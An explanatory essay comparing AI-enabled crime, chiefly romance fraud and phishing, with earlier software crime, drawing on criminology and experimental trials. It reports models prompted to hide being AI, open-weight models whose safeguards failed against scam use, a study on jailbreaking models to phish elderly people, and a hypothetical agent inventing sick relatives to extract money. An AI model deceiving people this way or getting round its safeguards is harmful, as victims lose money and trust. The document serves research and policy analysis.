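# Whether malicious AI-enabled harms differ in kind from harms already committed with existing software

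## Software crime before AI, and what a difference in kind would be

Malicious use of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to harm others. The term excludes harm that no person intended, such as accidents. Fraudsters, extortionists, stalkers and intruders used ordinary software for decades before they had AI, and researchers disagree about how well that record predicts what AI will enable. The continuity view is that AI-enabled harms are existing crimes done with a new tool. The threshold view is that a large enough change in cost, speed, scale or skill can amount to a change in kind. The autonomy view is that AI systems that choose their own means can cause harms unlike those of earlier software.

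Romance fraud is a convenient case because people have run it with each generation of tools. The fraudster poses as a suitor or friend, spends weeks winning someone's trust, and then steers that person towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders, mostly from compounds in Southeast Asia where crime syndicates use trafficked workers to run these scams on an industrial scale.

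Workers who run these scams by hand follow a playbook. They send out "wrong number" texts and dating-site messages in bulk, collect each respondent's age, job, family background and investment experience, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They then spend weeks exchanging affectionate, largely scripted messages with the promising ones. Senior staff take over when the target is about to send money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on opening conversations and building trust.

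Automating flirtation with a script is an old idea. In December 2007 the NZ Herald carried a Reuters report on CyberLover, a Russian program whose sellers advertised that it could chat up ten women at once and persuade them to hand over phone numbers. The sellers denied intending it for fraud, but PC Tools, an Australian antivirus firm, warned that identity thieves could use it.

With a chatbot, a person still runs each conversation but no longer has to write it. From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted the victim's messages into ChatGPT and pasted back its reply, in Arabic or Portuguese when needed. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers delivered to a compound in Myanmar, told the Associated Press about software built on American companies' AI models, which he used to chat with more than 100 people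 at a time. Kinetz reported in *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) that Koorimannil's smuggled records list about 50,000 targets in one month.

In the last version, an AI agent runs the whole scam. An operator gives it a goal and some accounts, and it finds lonely people, decides which of them are worth the effort, keeps up the courtship and asks for the money. Gressel and colleagues had heard of no syndicate that had automated the whole fraud; insiders told them that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the AI. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) has since found the reverse. It tested romance scams in a synthetic online environment and found that agents could cut the cost by more than 90% compared with human labour in scam centres. The agents used mid-sized open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. There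 are also signs of the practice outside the laboratory. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic described fake dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas had interacted with 25,000 people, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*.

### What criminals already did with ordinary software

In 2001 about 150 Russian-speaking cybercriminals met in Odessa to launch CarderPlanet, a web forum for trading stolen payment cards. Lusthaus (2024), in *Reconsidering Crime and Technology*, treats the meeting as the point where computer crime turned from mischief into an industry. CarderPlanet's officers took their titles from the Sicilian Mafia, reviewed goods before a vendor could sell them, and held the buyer's money in escrow on larger deals. Later markets copied these arrangements and sold almost everything an offender might need,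 including card numbers, email lists, malicious code, hacking for hire, and money laundering.

Software reduced the skill offenders needed. Blackshades, which contained no AI, sold for $40 through PayPal until a police crackdown in 2014. It let buyers with no technical ability spy on other people's computers or infect them with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One trafficked worker told Gressel and colleagues that a replica of an investment site, including its source code, cost a little over $200. In *Policing Cybercrimes*, Wall (2007) had already described how networked computers deskill criminal labour by automating it, while also letting one person run a complex crime from beginning to end.

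Other crimes committed with software were just as varied. Phishers sent millions of identical emails in the name of a bank. Jealous partners hid stalking software on phones to read messages and track the owners. Other offenders traded images of child sexual abuse or posted intimate pictures of people without their consent. Faked media also has a long history. In its report for 2025, the first to count AI-related complaints separately, the FBI said that people had manipulated video and audio for decades, PYMNTS reported in *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*.

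Criminologists usually divide computer crime into two categories, using terms that McGuire and Dowling (2013) established for the British Home Office in *Cyber crime*. Cyber-dependent crime is impossible without a computer or network. Examples include hacking, spreading viruses, and flooding a website with traffic until it fails. Cyber-enabled crime is traditional crime, such as fraud or theft, that computers increase in scale or reach but that people can still commit without them. Romance fraud is one example. The categories are less distinct than the definitions suggest. Ransomware uses malicious code to commit extortion, a much older crime, and Lusthaus points out that the same marketplaces sell goods for both categories.

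The two terms reflect an earlier version of the present dispute. Peter Grabosky argued in 2001 that online crime was mostly familiar crime in a new medium, "old wine in new bottles". David Wall had written in 1998 that much of it was so new that "new wine, but no bottles" described it better. According to Lusthaus, most scholars ended up closer to Grabosky's view, though the disagreement persisted in the field's use of the two categories.

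### Models, agents and the classes of AI crime

Older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data. Language models train on text and produce text, and a chatbot is a language model that answers when someone types to it. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools, such as a browser, a messaging account or a payment service, with little or no human direction between steps. Other software carries out each action the model selects and returns the result to the model, which then selects the next action.

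Gressel and colleagues built such an agent to test the trust-building stage. Each morning, one module wrote new instructions containing a fictional life story, the day's agenda, summaries of earlier days and the last 20 messages. A language model generated the replies, and other code split them into short messages, added typos and waited a plausible time before sending them. When a participant went quiet, a separate model call assessed whether a light check-in would be welcome. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted with both this agent and a human partner, believing that both were people. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app; 46% complied with the agent's request and 18% with the human's. The sample was small, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were also university recruits with six hours of training, whereas compound workers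 have months of practice and fear their supervisors. The agent had less freedom than the one in the example above, since the researchers chose the people it talked to and set its daily agenda.

In *Artificial intelligence and crime*, Hayward and Maas (2021) sort AI crimes by the AI's role. In crimes with AI, which include nearly all malicious use, the AI is the offender's tool. In crimes against AI, it is the target, as when someone corrupts the data a model learns from or puts stickers on a road sign so that a self-driving car ignores the speed limit. In crimes by AI, the system acts as an intermediary and its own operation produces the offence. The standard example is a minor one from 2015, when a group of artists set a program to buy random items on the dark web, the part of the internet that ordinary browsers do not reach, and it bought ecstasy, among other things. Swiss police seized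 the computer and the goods, and Hayward and Maas use the case to ask who, if anyone, had committed a crime.

A second scheme comes from Maras, in *AI crime*, written for UNICRI, the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice, and published in January 2026. Maras adopts three classes from Wall, who sorted offences by the computer's role. Crimes against the machine attack systems and data, crimes using the machine use it to reach and cheat a victim, and crimes in the machine consist of illegal content. Maras adds a fourth class, crimes by the machine, and describes it as an anticipated development. The word "against" has a narrower meaning in the first scheme, where the target is an AI system rather than any computer.

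| Example | Part the AI has | Part the machine has | Older term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A romance fraudster has a chatbot write the messages | with AI | using the machine | cyber-enabled |
| An intruder has a model write malicious code | with AI | against the machine | cyber-dependent |
| A saboteur corrupts a model's training data | against AI | against the machine | cyber-dependent |
| A user generates images of child sexual abuse | with AI | in the machine | cyber-enabled |
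| A shopping program buys drugs at random | by AI | by the machine | cyber-enabled |

These classes are useful for sorting cases, but deciding whether an AI version of a crime differs in kind from the earlier version requires a further test.

### Three tests for a difference in kind

To apply the removal test, one imagines the technology gone and considers what would remain of the crime. Wall applied it to the internet in *What are Cybercrimes?* (winter 2004–05) and placed offences on a spectrum. At one end, offenders who had only used the internet to communicate or look things up would go back to other means. In the middle, "hybrid" offenders such as global fraudsters would continue, but with fewer victims in fewer countries. At the other end, spam would disappear, and Wall called offences of that sort "true" cybercrimes.

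Applied here, the test removes the AI but keeps the internet. Hand-run and scripted fraud would be unchanged. Fraudsters using chatbots would return to human translators and copied phrases, and those using agents would return to rooms full of workers. The crime is therefore old in all four versions. But it is also a hybrid in Wall's sense, and the test doesn't specify how much a crime must shrink for the difference to matter. If agents cost less than a tenth of what workers cost, an operator with a fixed budget can run more than ten times as many courtships, and removing the AI would eliminate over nine in ten of them. Romance fraud would survive as a type of crime, but most of that operator's victims would never have encountered it.

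The result of Wall's test also depends on how one describes the offence. Wall's early article lists phishing among the crimes that would disappear without the internet, but if phishing is described as "impersonating a bank to get at someone's money", it can also be done by post. The book *Networked Crime* applies the test to fields from hate speech to fraud, and its concluding chapter reports no straightforward pass or fail in any of them.

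The defence test is whether existing protections and laws still work against the new version of a crime. This is why Wall cared about the spectrum. Existing laws mostly cover traditional and hybrid crimes, and investigators can use what they already know, so the legal problems tend to be procedural. True cybercrimes are harder for regulators to deal with.

Fraud law covers the romance fraud whether a person runs it by hand, by script or by chatbot, or orders an agent to do it, because in each case someone sets out to deceive a victim for money. Enforcement was already poor before AI. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators are ever caught. Because enforcement was already failing, its failure cannot show that AI changed anything, so defences that used to work are a better test. Clumsy grammar once gave many foreign fraudsters away, but AI translation has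 removed much of that clue, as Tong notes in *The New Actor* (2025). Police can also raid a compound where people run scams, but that option is lost when an agent runs the scam without one.

Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used moderation tools, and the tools flagged none of them. They attribute this to each message looking harmless on its own. The same small talk would look just as harmless if a worker had typed it, so this failure is not evidence of a new kind of crime. AI has also brought a defence that hand-run fraud never faced, the safeguards (training, filters and account checks) that developers use to stop harmful use of a model. In the 2025 experiment, a one-sentence instruction made two commercial models hide that they were AI. By December 2026, Francis and colleagues found that the safety features of the most advanced models held up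 against romance scams, while those of mid-sized open-weight models did not. The verdict for agent-run fraud is therefore mixed and can change with the choice of model.

The offender test is whether a human intended the harm and chose the means. The first three versions meet both conditions. The syndicate wrote the playbook, the programmer wrote the script, and the worker with the chatbot decides what to paste and whom to send it to. Tong regards AI-facilitated crime as an extension of cybercrime on these same grounds, because humans start it intentionally, profit from it, and are legally responsible for it.

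When an AI agent carries out a crime, the person who intends it may not know the details. An operator who orders a romance fraud, for example, intends the harm but may never learn the victims' names or which lies worked on them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a more extreme scenario, in which a user asks an agent for help with a bank robbery, and the agent plans it and hires people for the physical tasks, some of whom may not know they are taking part in a crime. Both cases are still malicious use, because somebody wanted the crime to happen.

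Suppose instead that the owner of a lawful dating app tells an agent to raise income from subscribers, and the agent starts inventing sick relatives who need money. The victims lose as much as before, but nobody intended a fraud. Criminologists have begun to look for words for this. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) distinguishes deviant behaviour by machines, which departs from expected norms, from unlawful behaviour, which breaks some kind of rule, and criminal behaviour, which falls under criminal law. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) chose "deviant" for the 2026 incidents in which AI agents reached external systems without human direction, arguing that "crime" implies an intent the systems do not have.

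So the agent-run romance fraud is an old crime by the removal test and a partly new problem by the defence test. By the offender test, the answer depends on what the operator asked for. More facts about the case would not reconcile these answers, because the first test concerns the type of offence, the second the state of the protections, and the third the people behind the crime. A bank's fraud team has good reason to care about the defence test and can mostly ignore intent, which a criminal court has to consider. Part of the disagreement between the three views is over which of these matters most, and better evidence about AI will not settle that part.

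## The case that existing misuse is the best guide

The phrase "old wine in new bottles" was based on a general theory of what causes crime. The theory holds that a crime results from a motive, an opportunity and the absence of a capable guardian, meaning anyone or anything that would have prevented it. Grabosky applied it to internet crime in *Virtual Criminality*, a short 2001 essay that also appeared in Spanish as *Criminalidad virtual* (2019).

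On this account, motives do not change. Grabosky listed greed, lust, power, revenge, adventure and the pull of the forbidden, along with the intellectual challenge of mastering a complex system. A child abuser who finds a victim in a chat room uses it as others used the bus stop or the schoolyard. Opportunities grow, because every new connection between computers puts more victims within reach of more offenders, so Grabosky expected online fraud to increase with online commerce. He thought internet users would have to be their own first guardians, just as people who could afford alarms bought them because the police had never recovered most burgled property.

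The forecast about fraud held up. *A “sophisticated attack”?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) puts cybercrime at around half of all acquisitive crime, meaning crime committed for gain. Grabosky's claim was narrower than the slogan. In *The nature of trust in the online world*, a 2001 article for the Australian newspaper The Age, he called two things unprecedented: a thief could now act at the speed of light, and from the other side of the world.

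Offenders can change even when their motives don't. A group of cybercrime researchers observed on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security research blog, that the people who phish for bank details are not the people who used to burgle houses. The two groups differ in background, skills and organisation. Police who used what they knew about burglars to predict online crime would have looked for the wrong people, even though they had the motive right. The continuity view of AI is easier to defend because it relies on the record of crimes already committed with software.

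### Misuse of a general-purpose tool

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument about AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. The word does not mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

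Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. In their example, an attacker targeting an employee of a large company uses AI to scan social media profiles, pick out people who have posted personal information, write each of them a tailored email, and exploit the accounts of those who give up their passwords. Marketers also want persuasive emails to particular people, and their requests look much the same as the attacker's. The attacker's own code links the steps together, and the model never receives that code. A model strict enough to refuse the attacker would therefore refuse the marketer too. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

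The harm happens when the message reaches an inbox and someone believes it, so they would put the main defences there. Elsewhere in the essay, when discussing dangers such as mass surveillance and inequality, they describe AI as an amplifier for people and organisations pursuing their own interests, which is close to Grabosky's point about motives.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of the tasks in their example is malicious in itself. This is convincing for the email but much less so for the last step, because a model told to log in to strangers' accounts with harvested passwords already has most of the context it needs to recognize misuse. An attacker can hide the pattern by splitting the work among separate conversations. The pattern is somewhat harder to hide when one agent does the whole job, because the agent needs a goal to plan towards, though the attacker can still lie about the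 goal and claim to be testing the company's security. The argument therefore applies better to piecemeal use of chatbots than to agents.

### Where criminals get their technology

The economic case for continuity starts from the claim that criminals rarely invent new types of attack. According to Collier and Clayton, these nearly always come from academics and security professionals, who publish them, or from states, which don't. Criminals later adopt a few, but most are like Rowhammer, which corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. Researchers found it fascinating, but nobody has used it at scale.

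Attacks that work in practice usually use old techniques. In 2015 British teenagers broke into the internet provider TalkTalk by SQL injection, in which an intruder puts database commands into the text that a website accepts from visitors. The technique existed before the teenagers were born. Although TalkTalk told its customers that the criminals were "very smart", the regulator later fined the company £400,000 for neglecting the most basic precautions.

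Collier and Clayton think such exaggeration is routine because everyone involved gains from it. The offender looks clever, the victim looks blameless, the police have an excuse for not catching anyone, and security firms have something to sell. A company that blames its losses on an AI-powered attack has the same incentive to exaggerate, which is a reason to check such reports but not to dismiss them all. Collier and Clayton accept that a few attacks were sophisticated, including Stuxnet, the program that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme.

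Criminals have put their ingenuity into the business side of cybercrime. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes computer crime in the 1980s and early 1990s as the work of a few skilled people who built their own tools. Some of them began selling the tools. Buyers often couldn't get them to work and paid for help, and sellers found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge for access, an arrangement known as crime as a service. A customer can now order a flood of traffic against a website for a few pounds. Ransomware sellers provide the malicious code, a dashboard to track its progress and storage for stolen files, so the buyer only has to deliver the code, set the ransom, collect it and launder the money.

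The buyers do most of the direct harm. Collier and Clayton call them entrepreneurs who rarely know much about technology and succeed through marketing, customer management and persistence. Other people do the dull work of keeping servers running, and *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes their boredom in a subculture better known for excitement.

This history is relevant to uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with the tools and information they already had. A novice who can rent a finished attack gains little from a chatbot that helps to write one. But buying an attack is harder than the phrase "as a service" suggests. In his 2020 doctoral research, Rolf van Wegberg found that aspiring cybercriminals still faced many barriers, according to TU Delft's *Cybercriminals don't simply buy their technology off the shelf*. His finding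 gives the continuity view some support, because years of cheap supply had not made cybercrime accessible to everyone, but it also means there were still barriers that AI could lower.

Collier and Clayton wrote some months before the release of ChatGPT. They trace new attacks to places with money, time, patience and trained staff, which criminal groups have lacked. If an AI system could do some of the research for these groups, the reason for the pattern would weaken, and evidence from before 2022 cannot show whether the pattern would continue.

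### One fraud in six stages

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats crime as a business and models it in six stages. A new kind of crime needs certain preconditions. Offenders must then overcome barriers to entry, find a path to scale and get past bottlenecks. They depend on defenders being absent or frustrated, and eventually the crime reaches saturation. On Light Blue Touchpaper, the same researchers compared being a cybercriminal to running a tech startup "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Without outside investors, a gang has to fund each new venture from its takings.

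A case that Collier and Clayton describe as run-of-the-mill shows how the stages work. In April 2020 a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire set up a copy of Love2shop, a British gift voucher site, and bought Google adverts so that his copy appeared above the real one. He took it down after a week, having made £6,000. When the police arrested him that August, they found 12,000 credit card numbers, presumably from other scams, and 197 PayPal accounts that had received a total of £323,000.

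The fraud required only what legitimate industry had produced: an online voucher shop, customers who reached it through a search engine, adverts that anyone could buy, and payment accounts that anyone could open. It did not require AI, and its requirements would be the same today.

The barrier to entry was making a convincing website. A language model makes this easier by writing the code and the sales copy, but a schoolboy had managed it without one. Ready-made kits for phishing sites had long been on sale, and Collier and Clayton say the kits had barely changed in 15 years. So AI makes the largest visible difference to a step that was already easy.

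AI does remove a real limit on scale, however, and anyone defending the continuity view should acknowledge this. To grow, the boy would have needed to make more copies of more shops, perhaps in several languages, and to have someone answer customers and replace each site when it came down. Hughes and colleagues identify this tedious administrative work as a key obstacle to growth in many criminal businesses. An AI agent can do much of it, so one person could run dozens of shops instead of the boy's one.

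More sales then mean more money to cash out, which is a bottleneck. The 197 accounts received about £1,640 each on average, and criminals open so many accounts to avoid attracting notice. At the same rate, ten times the money would take nearly 2,000 accounts. An offender might use AI to fake identity documents, but the payment company decides which accounts to open and which to freeze, and it can freeze one without knowing who or what wrote the website. Investigators have long seen payment as a weak point. Clayton (2015) cites earlier research on a criminal supply chain in which three banks handled 95% of the payments and changing banks took the criminals time and money.

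Trust between criminals is a bottleneck too. Anyone selling stolen card numbers has to deal with strangers who may cheat or may be police officers. Lusthaus (2025), in *The Cybercrime Industry*, treats it as a paradox that an industry grew up amid intense distrust, and CarderPlanet's escrow services and vendor reviews were early attempts to manage it. A chatbot can't vouch for a buyer, but AI may reduce the number of partners a fraudster needs by replacing the hired coder, the translator and the person who answers the emails. Hughes and colleagues describe a hypothetical extreme, a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that one person could run almost alone. That person would have fewer partners to trust, though trusting them would be no easier, and the money launderer would probably be the last partner AI replaced.

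Defenders did respond in the Love2shop case, though slowly. Customers complained, and the police investigated and found the boy's records unencrypted. If he had run fifty sites for a day each, he might have produced fifty complaints in different places, each too small to justify an investigation.

Saturation comes from competition for victims. A limited number of people search for gift vouchers on a given day, and only one advertiser at a time can hold the top position on the results page. If AI lets a thousand people try the same fraud, they bid against each other for the same shoppers, who also grow warier. The number of fake shops could rise a hundredfold while the total stolen rose far less. The total could still rise, because machine translation lets fraudsters reach shoppers in countries where the first fraudsters never worked.

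### What the view predicts

People who hold the continuity view therefore expect familiar crimes and familiar victims. They expect AI to appear first in crimes that offenders already committed mostly with scripts and templates. The victims will be familiar because fraud follows ordinary commerce to the people who shop, bank and look for company online. Offenders will use the same mainstream tools as everyone else, as the compound workers did when they pasted victims' messages into ChatGPT. The harm will also grow gradually, which is consistent with the little disruption that Hughes and colleagues found in forum posts up to December 2025.

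Gradual growth is the least certain of these expectations. Narayanan and Kapoor point to electricity, which brought factories little gain for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. But much of their case for slow adoption concerns fields such as medicine and driving, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators insist on caution. Fraudsters have no safety regulator and lose almost nothing when a message fails. Hughes and colleagues have a better reason to expect slow growth, because criminals have no outside capital and share information badly, and the police or rivals end many of their experiments.

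Even that reason has exceptions. Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in 2021 in widely used server logging software, was trivial to exploit. Collier and Clayton note that in such cases attackers may need only a few hours to hit very large numbers of systems. Little keeps growth gradual when offenders were held back only by a lack of knowledge and can do damage without first arranging a way to cash out.

### Whether "the same crime" can mean anything

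The main weakness of the continuity view is that "the same crime" can stretch to fit any case. Greed and revenge would explain crimes committed with any technology, so no future crime could count against the claim that motives are old. Loose comparisons with older things are also always available, as when Grabosky compared malicious programs to the original Trojan Horse and asked whether aggressive role-play in chat rooms was any worse than a performance of *Hamlet*.

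Critics objected from the start. According to Norrie's summary in *Dialogue and Debate*, Wanda Capeller argued in the same journal debate that the internet had created new forms of crime and called for a new criminology. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops lists features of the internet that favour crime, including automation, massive scale and the chance to combine many losses that are each too small for the victim to notice. He quotes the retort that there is "an awful lot of wine in very many, differently shaped and capacious bottles". Miguel Cano Paños, who translated Grabosky's essay into Spanish, accepts in his preface that the elements of crime are the same online but says they combine differently, with victims more exposed and guardians less able to protect them.

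The best reply is to fix the description before looking at the case. Anglo-American law already defines a crime by its conduct, intent and forbidden result. Susan Brenner started from those elements when she asked in 2001 whether cybercrimes differ from crimes at all, as she recalled in CircleID's *Crime vs. Cybercrime* (2005). An act can count as new under this standard. The law of theft originally covered only things that a thief could physically remove, and the law of fraud covered only the deception of another person, as Grabosky explained in The Age. Someone who tricked a cash machine had deceived nobody, and most developed countries now have laws that cover it. The fake voucher shop is not new under the same standard, because whoever or whatever writes the website, a person sets out to obtain money by a false claim and somebody else loses it.

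The six stages provide another fixed description, one that is more useful for forecasting. By that standard, a fraud committed with AI is the same crime as long as the same things limit it. If fraudsters no longer had trouble cashing out, or if fake shops could multiply without competing for shoppers, the continuity view would be wrong about fraud even though the wording of the statute still applied. People who defend the view this way can no longer rely on old motives and old offences to predict the amount of harm, and they have to check each limit again whenever the tools change.

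## The case that cheaper and faster crime becomes a different problem

Fraud is limited partly by labour, because somebody has to study the victim, write the messages and answer the replies. The threshold view starts from what happens when that work becomes nearly free. Brundage, Avin and colleagues gave an early statement of this view in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), almost five years before ChatGPT. They predicted three changes unless defenders adapted. Existing threats would expand, because cheaper attacks let more people carry them out, more often and against more targets. New threats would appear. The typical attack would also change in character, becoming more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

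The continuity view also expects more of the same crimes, so it shares most of the first prediction. But Brundage and colleagues added that offenders may start attacking people they used to leave alone because those people weren't worth the effort. The effort an attack required had protected them, but nobody designed or maintains it as a safeguard.

The second prediction supports the threshold view least. Some of the new threats involve tasks no person could do, such as steering every drone in a swarm, and others exploit weaknesses in AI systems themselves. If these threats are new, it is because the technique or the target is new, whereas the threshold view is about old techniques that have become cheap.

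Brundage and colleagues' third prediction, that AI would weaken the trade-off between the number of attacks and their quality, is the most useful to this case. Attackers have had to choose between many crude attempts and a few good ones. Ordinary phishing sends everyone the same email and makes money despite a tiny success rate. Spear phishing, which uses facts about the recipient, works better but takes skilled labour, so offenders reserved it for valuable targets. Mass attacks and tailored attacks are both old, but offenders could rarely afford to tailor attacks on a mass scale.

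### When more becomes different

The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in a 2021 report, "The Coming AI Hackers", that AI systems would exploit weaknesses with a speed, scale and scope that made for "a difference in kind" (quoted in Route Fifty's *When artificial intelligence learns to attack us*, 2021). Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, argue that an AI agent needs to excel in only one of four dimensions (speed, scale, scope or sophistication) to be useful to an attacker. In romance fraud, speed would be how quickly an agent replies and moves on, and scale would be the number of courtships it runs at once. Scope would be the range of languages and platforms it can work in, and sophistication would be how well it persuades.

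The argument that more crime becomes a different problem depends on the people who respond to it. In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, Schneier (2021) points out that societies developed their ways of dealing with hacks when all hackers were human. He counts lawful tricks as hacks, and his example is a tax authority that can close the occasional loophole but not dozens at once.

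The same effect would appear at a hypothetical bank fraud desk that can investigate 100 cases a week. The desk keeps up with 90 new cases a week, but a rise of only a third, to 120, makes its backlog grow by 20 cases every week. Customers who report a theft in December then wait longer than those who reported one in June.

The bank can hire more staff or give them better software, so the argument depends on whether attacks grow faster than the response. Schneier expects AI to favour defenders in the long run, because they can use it to find flaws in software and rules before releasing them. He sees the main danger in the transition. If he is right, the difference in kind might last only until defenders catch up, although the phrase suggests a lasting difference.

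If AI lets people commit crimes without first learning the skills, it may also change who the offenders are. *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, an essay on Schneier's website, describes the "script kiddies", a mocking name for people who attacked computers with tools they could not have written. The essay argues that long training usually teaches restraint along with skill, which is why murderous doctors are rare although any doctor knows how to poison someone. Doctors also have licences and good incomes to lose, so training may matter less than the essay supposes. Both explanations predict less restraint in someone who gets the ability from a chatbot, because that person has neither the training nor the career.

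### The smallest target worth attacking

A short formula shows how a fall in cost brings in new victims. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, V the gain if it does, and c the cost of trying. An attack pays when

pV > c, or equivalently V > c/p.

The ratio c/p is a floor. An offender who cares only about money leaves alone anyone who would yield less.

Suppose an attempt costs $20, mostly in wages, and one in 100 succeeds. Offenders then spend an average of $2,000 per victim and must take more than that from each to profit. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to 20 cents and the success rate stays the same, they need to take just over $20. Offenders who had looked for company accounts departments and people with savings could then also profit from attacking students, people living on benefits, teenagers with a first bank card and the treasurer of a village choir.

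In a hypothetical town, 500 residents could each lose $5,000 to a fraudster and another 8,500 could each lose $200. If the smallest theft worth attempting is $2,000, the fraudster targets only the first group, succeeds with 1% of them and takes $25,000 from five victims. If that minimum falls to $20, the fraudster targets all 9,000 and, at the same success rate, takes $42,000 from 90 victims. The number of victims rises eighteenfold, but the money stolen rises by only about two-thirds, and almost all the new cases are too small to interest the police.

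Offenders seldom know in advance how much money they can get from a victim, so scam compounds screen out poorer people before starting weeks of courtship. They have less reason to screen anyone out when the courtship costs pennies.

The success rate is unlikely to stay at one in 100 once everyone uses the method. People who get five emails a week from strangers who know their job title will stop answering them.

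| Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Smallest gain worth an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 in 100 | $2,000 |
| $0.20 | 1 in 100 | $20 |
| $0.20 | 1 in 1,000 | $200 |
| $0.20 | 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 |

The old floor returns only when p has fallen by the same factor as c, in this case a hundredfold. Even then, offenders could send a hundred times as many messages for the same money. Residents would also have become so suspicious that they ignored real messages from a bank or a new employer, a loss that crime figures would not include.

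### Trials of AI-written phishing

Whether AI lowers the barrier to entry for phishing depends on how well AI-written messages perform against human ones. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), a trial with 112 participants, people clicked on 30–44% of emails written by GPT-4 and 69–79% of those people wrote using a set of rules for persuasive phishing. In another small trial a year later, the gap had closed.

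For that trial, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Participants gave their affiliation and field. An AI tool then searched the web for each person in the AI groups, wrote a profile and composed an email. The share of people who clicked the link was 12% for an ordinary scam email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for a fully automated email and 56% when a person could correct the AI's work. With only about 25 people in each group, the match between human experts and AI is approximate. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, published in a journal in June 2026, reports the same trial with the same click rates, so it is not a test of newer models.

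Heiding and colleagues had no data on how many clicks on phishing emails lead to a payment, so they borrowed a median rate of 2.35% from legitimate marketing. They allowed 30 minutes of labour for a human-written email, and one minute plus five cents for an AI-written one. At the Russian average wage, which they used for offenders abroad, a successful phish would have to bring in about $216 to cover the cost of human-written emails, or $11 for AI-written ones. They assumed that it brings in $136, so only the AI-written emails would be profitable.

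That comparison favors AI more than the trial did. The human experts wrote one email, about an interdisciplinary research project, and sent it to their whole group. Spreading the half hour of work over 25 recipients lowers the human floor to about $9, slightly below the AI's. Heiding and colleagues reply that one text would not suit a larger and more varied audience. That is plausible, but it means AI saves little when the targets have much in common. Attackers also have to build the tool, at an estimated cost of $16,120, and would have to target about 10,000 people to break even at the median rate. The researchers also warn that large profits may last only until people and companies adapt.

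AI did worse in a much larger trial, but the results still support the mechanism. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 staff of a German university as part of its security training. Given only an email address, small open-weight models searched for the person, wrote a profile, chose a plausible sender and composed a message, for about three cents per email. These personalized emails had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by AI and 4.1% for generic emails written by people. Emails by a researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 recipients had a click rate of 24.2%.

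The human was more than twice as persuasive as the AI, but at the same Russian wage, seven minutes of human work costs about 64 cents, or $2.64 per click, compared with 30 cents per click for the AI. An attacker can accept a lower success rate if the cost per attempt falls by a larger proportion.

The headline figures overstate the advantage over generic phishing. Everyone who received a personal email had public information online, but most people who received a generic one had none. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to some people with a comparable online presence. Among those with the least information online, 12.7% clicked on the personal email and 7.6% on the AI's generic one. Among those with the most, the figures were 6.3% and 5.6%. Each extra click from personalizing the emails therefore cost about 60 cents in the first group and over $4 in the second. These generic groups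 had only about 100 people each, so the estimates are rough. In other respects the trial probably understated the danger, because the staff had training and a warning a week beforehand, and commercial models would have written better profiles.

More information didn't help partly because the AI's emails to people with long profiles drifted away from the facts in those profiles. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails containing the workers' own workplace details. With each added layer of detail, such as job duties or a colleague's name, the odds that a worker would choose to open the link rose by 28%, but wrong or vague details aroused suspicion. The workers knew that the emails were fake, so these are stated intentions. Among those who would not click, more chose to delete the personalised emails and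 fewer chose to report them, so a security team that relies on reports would hear about fewer attacks.

People other than employees also post enough online for a model to personalise a phishing email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) found that ten public Instagram posts were enough. Most emails used only one or two real facts, and the model made up the rest. Participants in a user study rated such emails more convincing than real phishing samples, though the researchers sent none to the people described. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports a trial in which AI-written phishing was sent to 108 older volunteers, and 11% fell for it.

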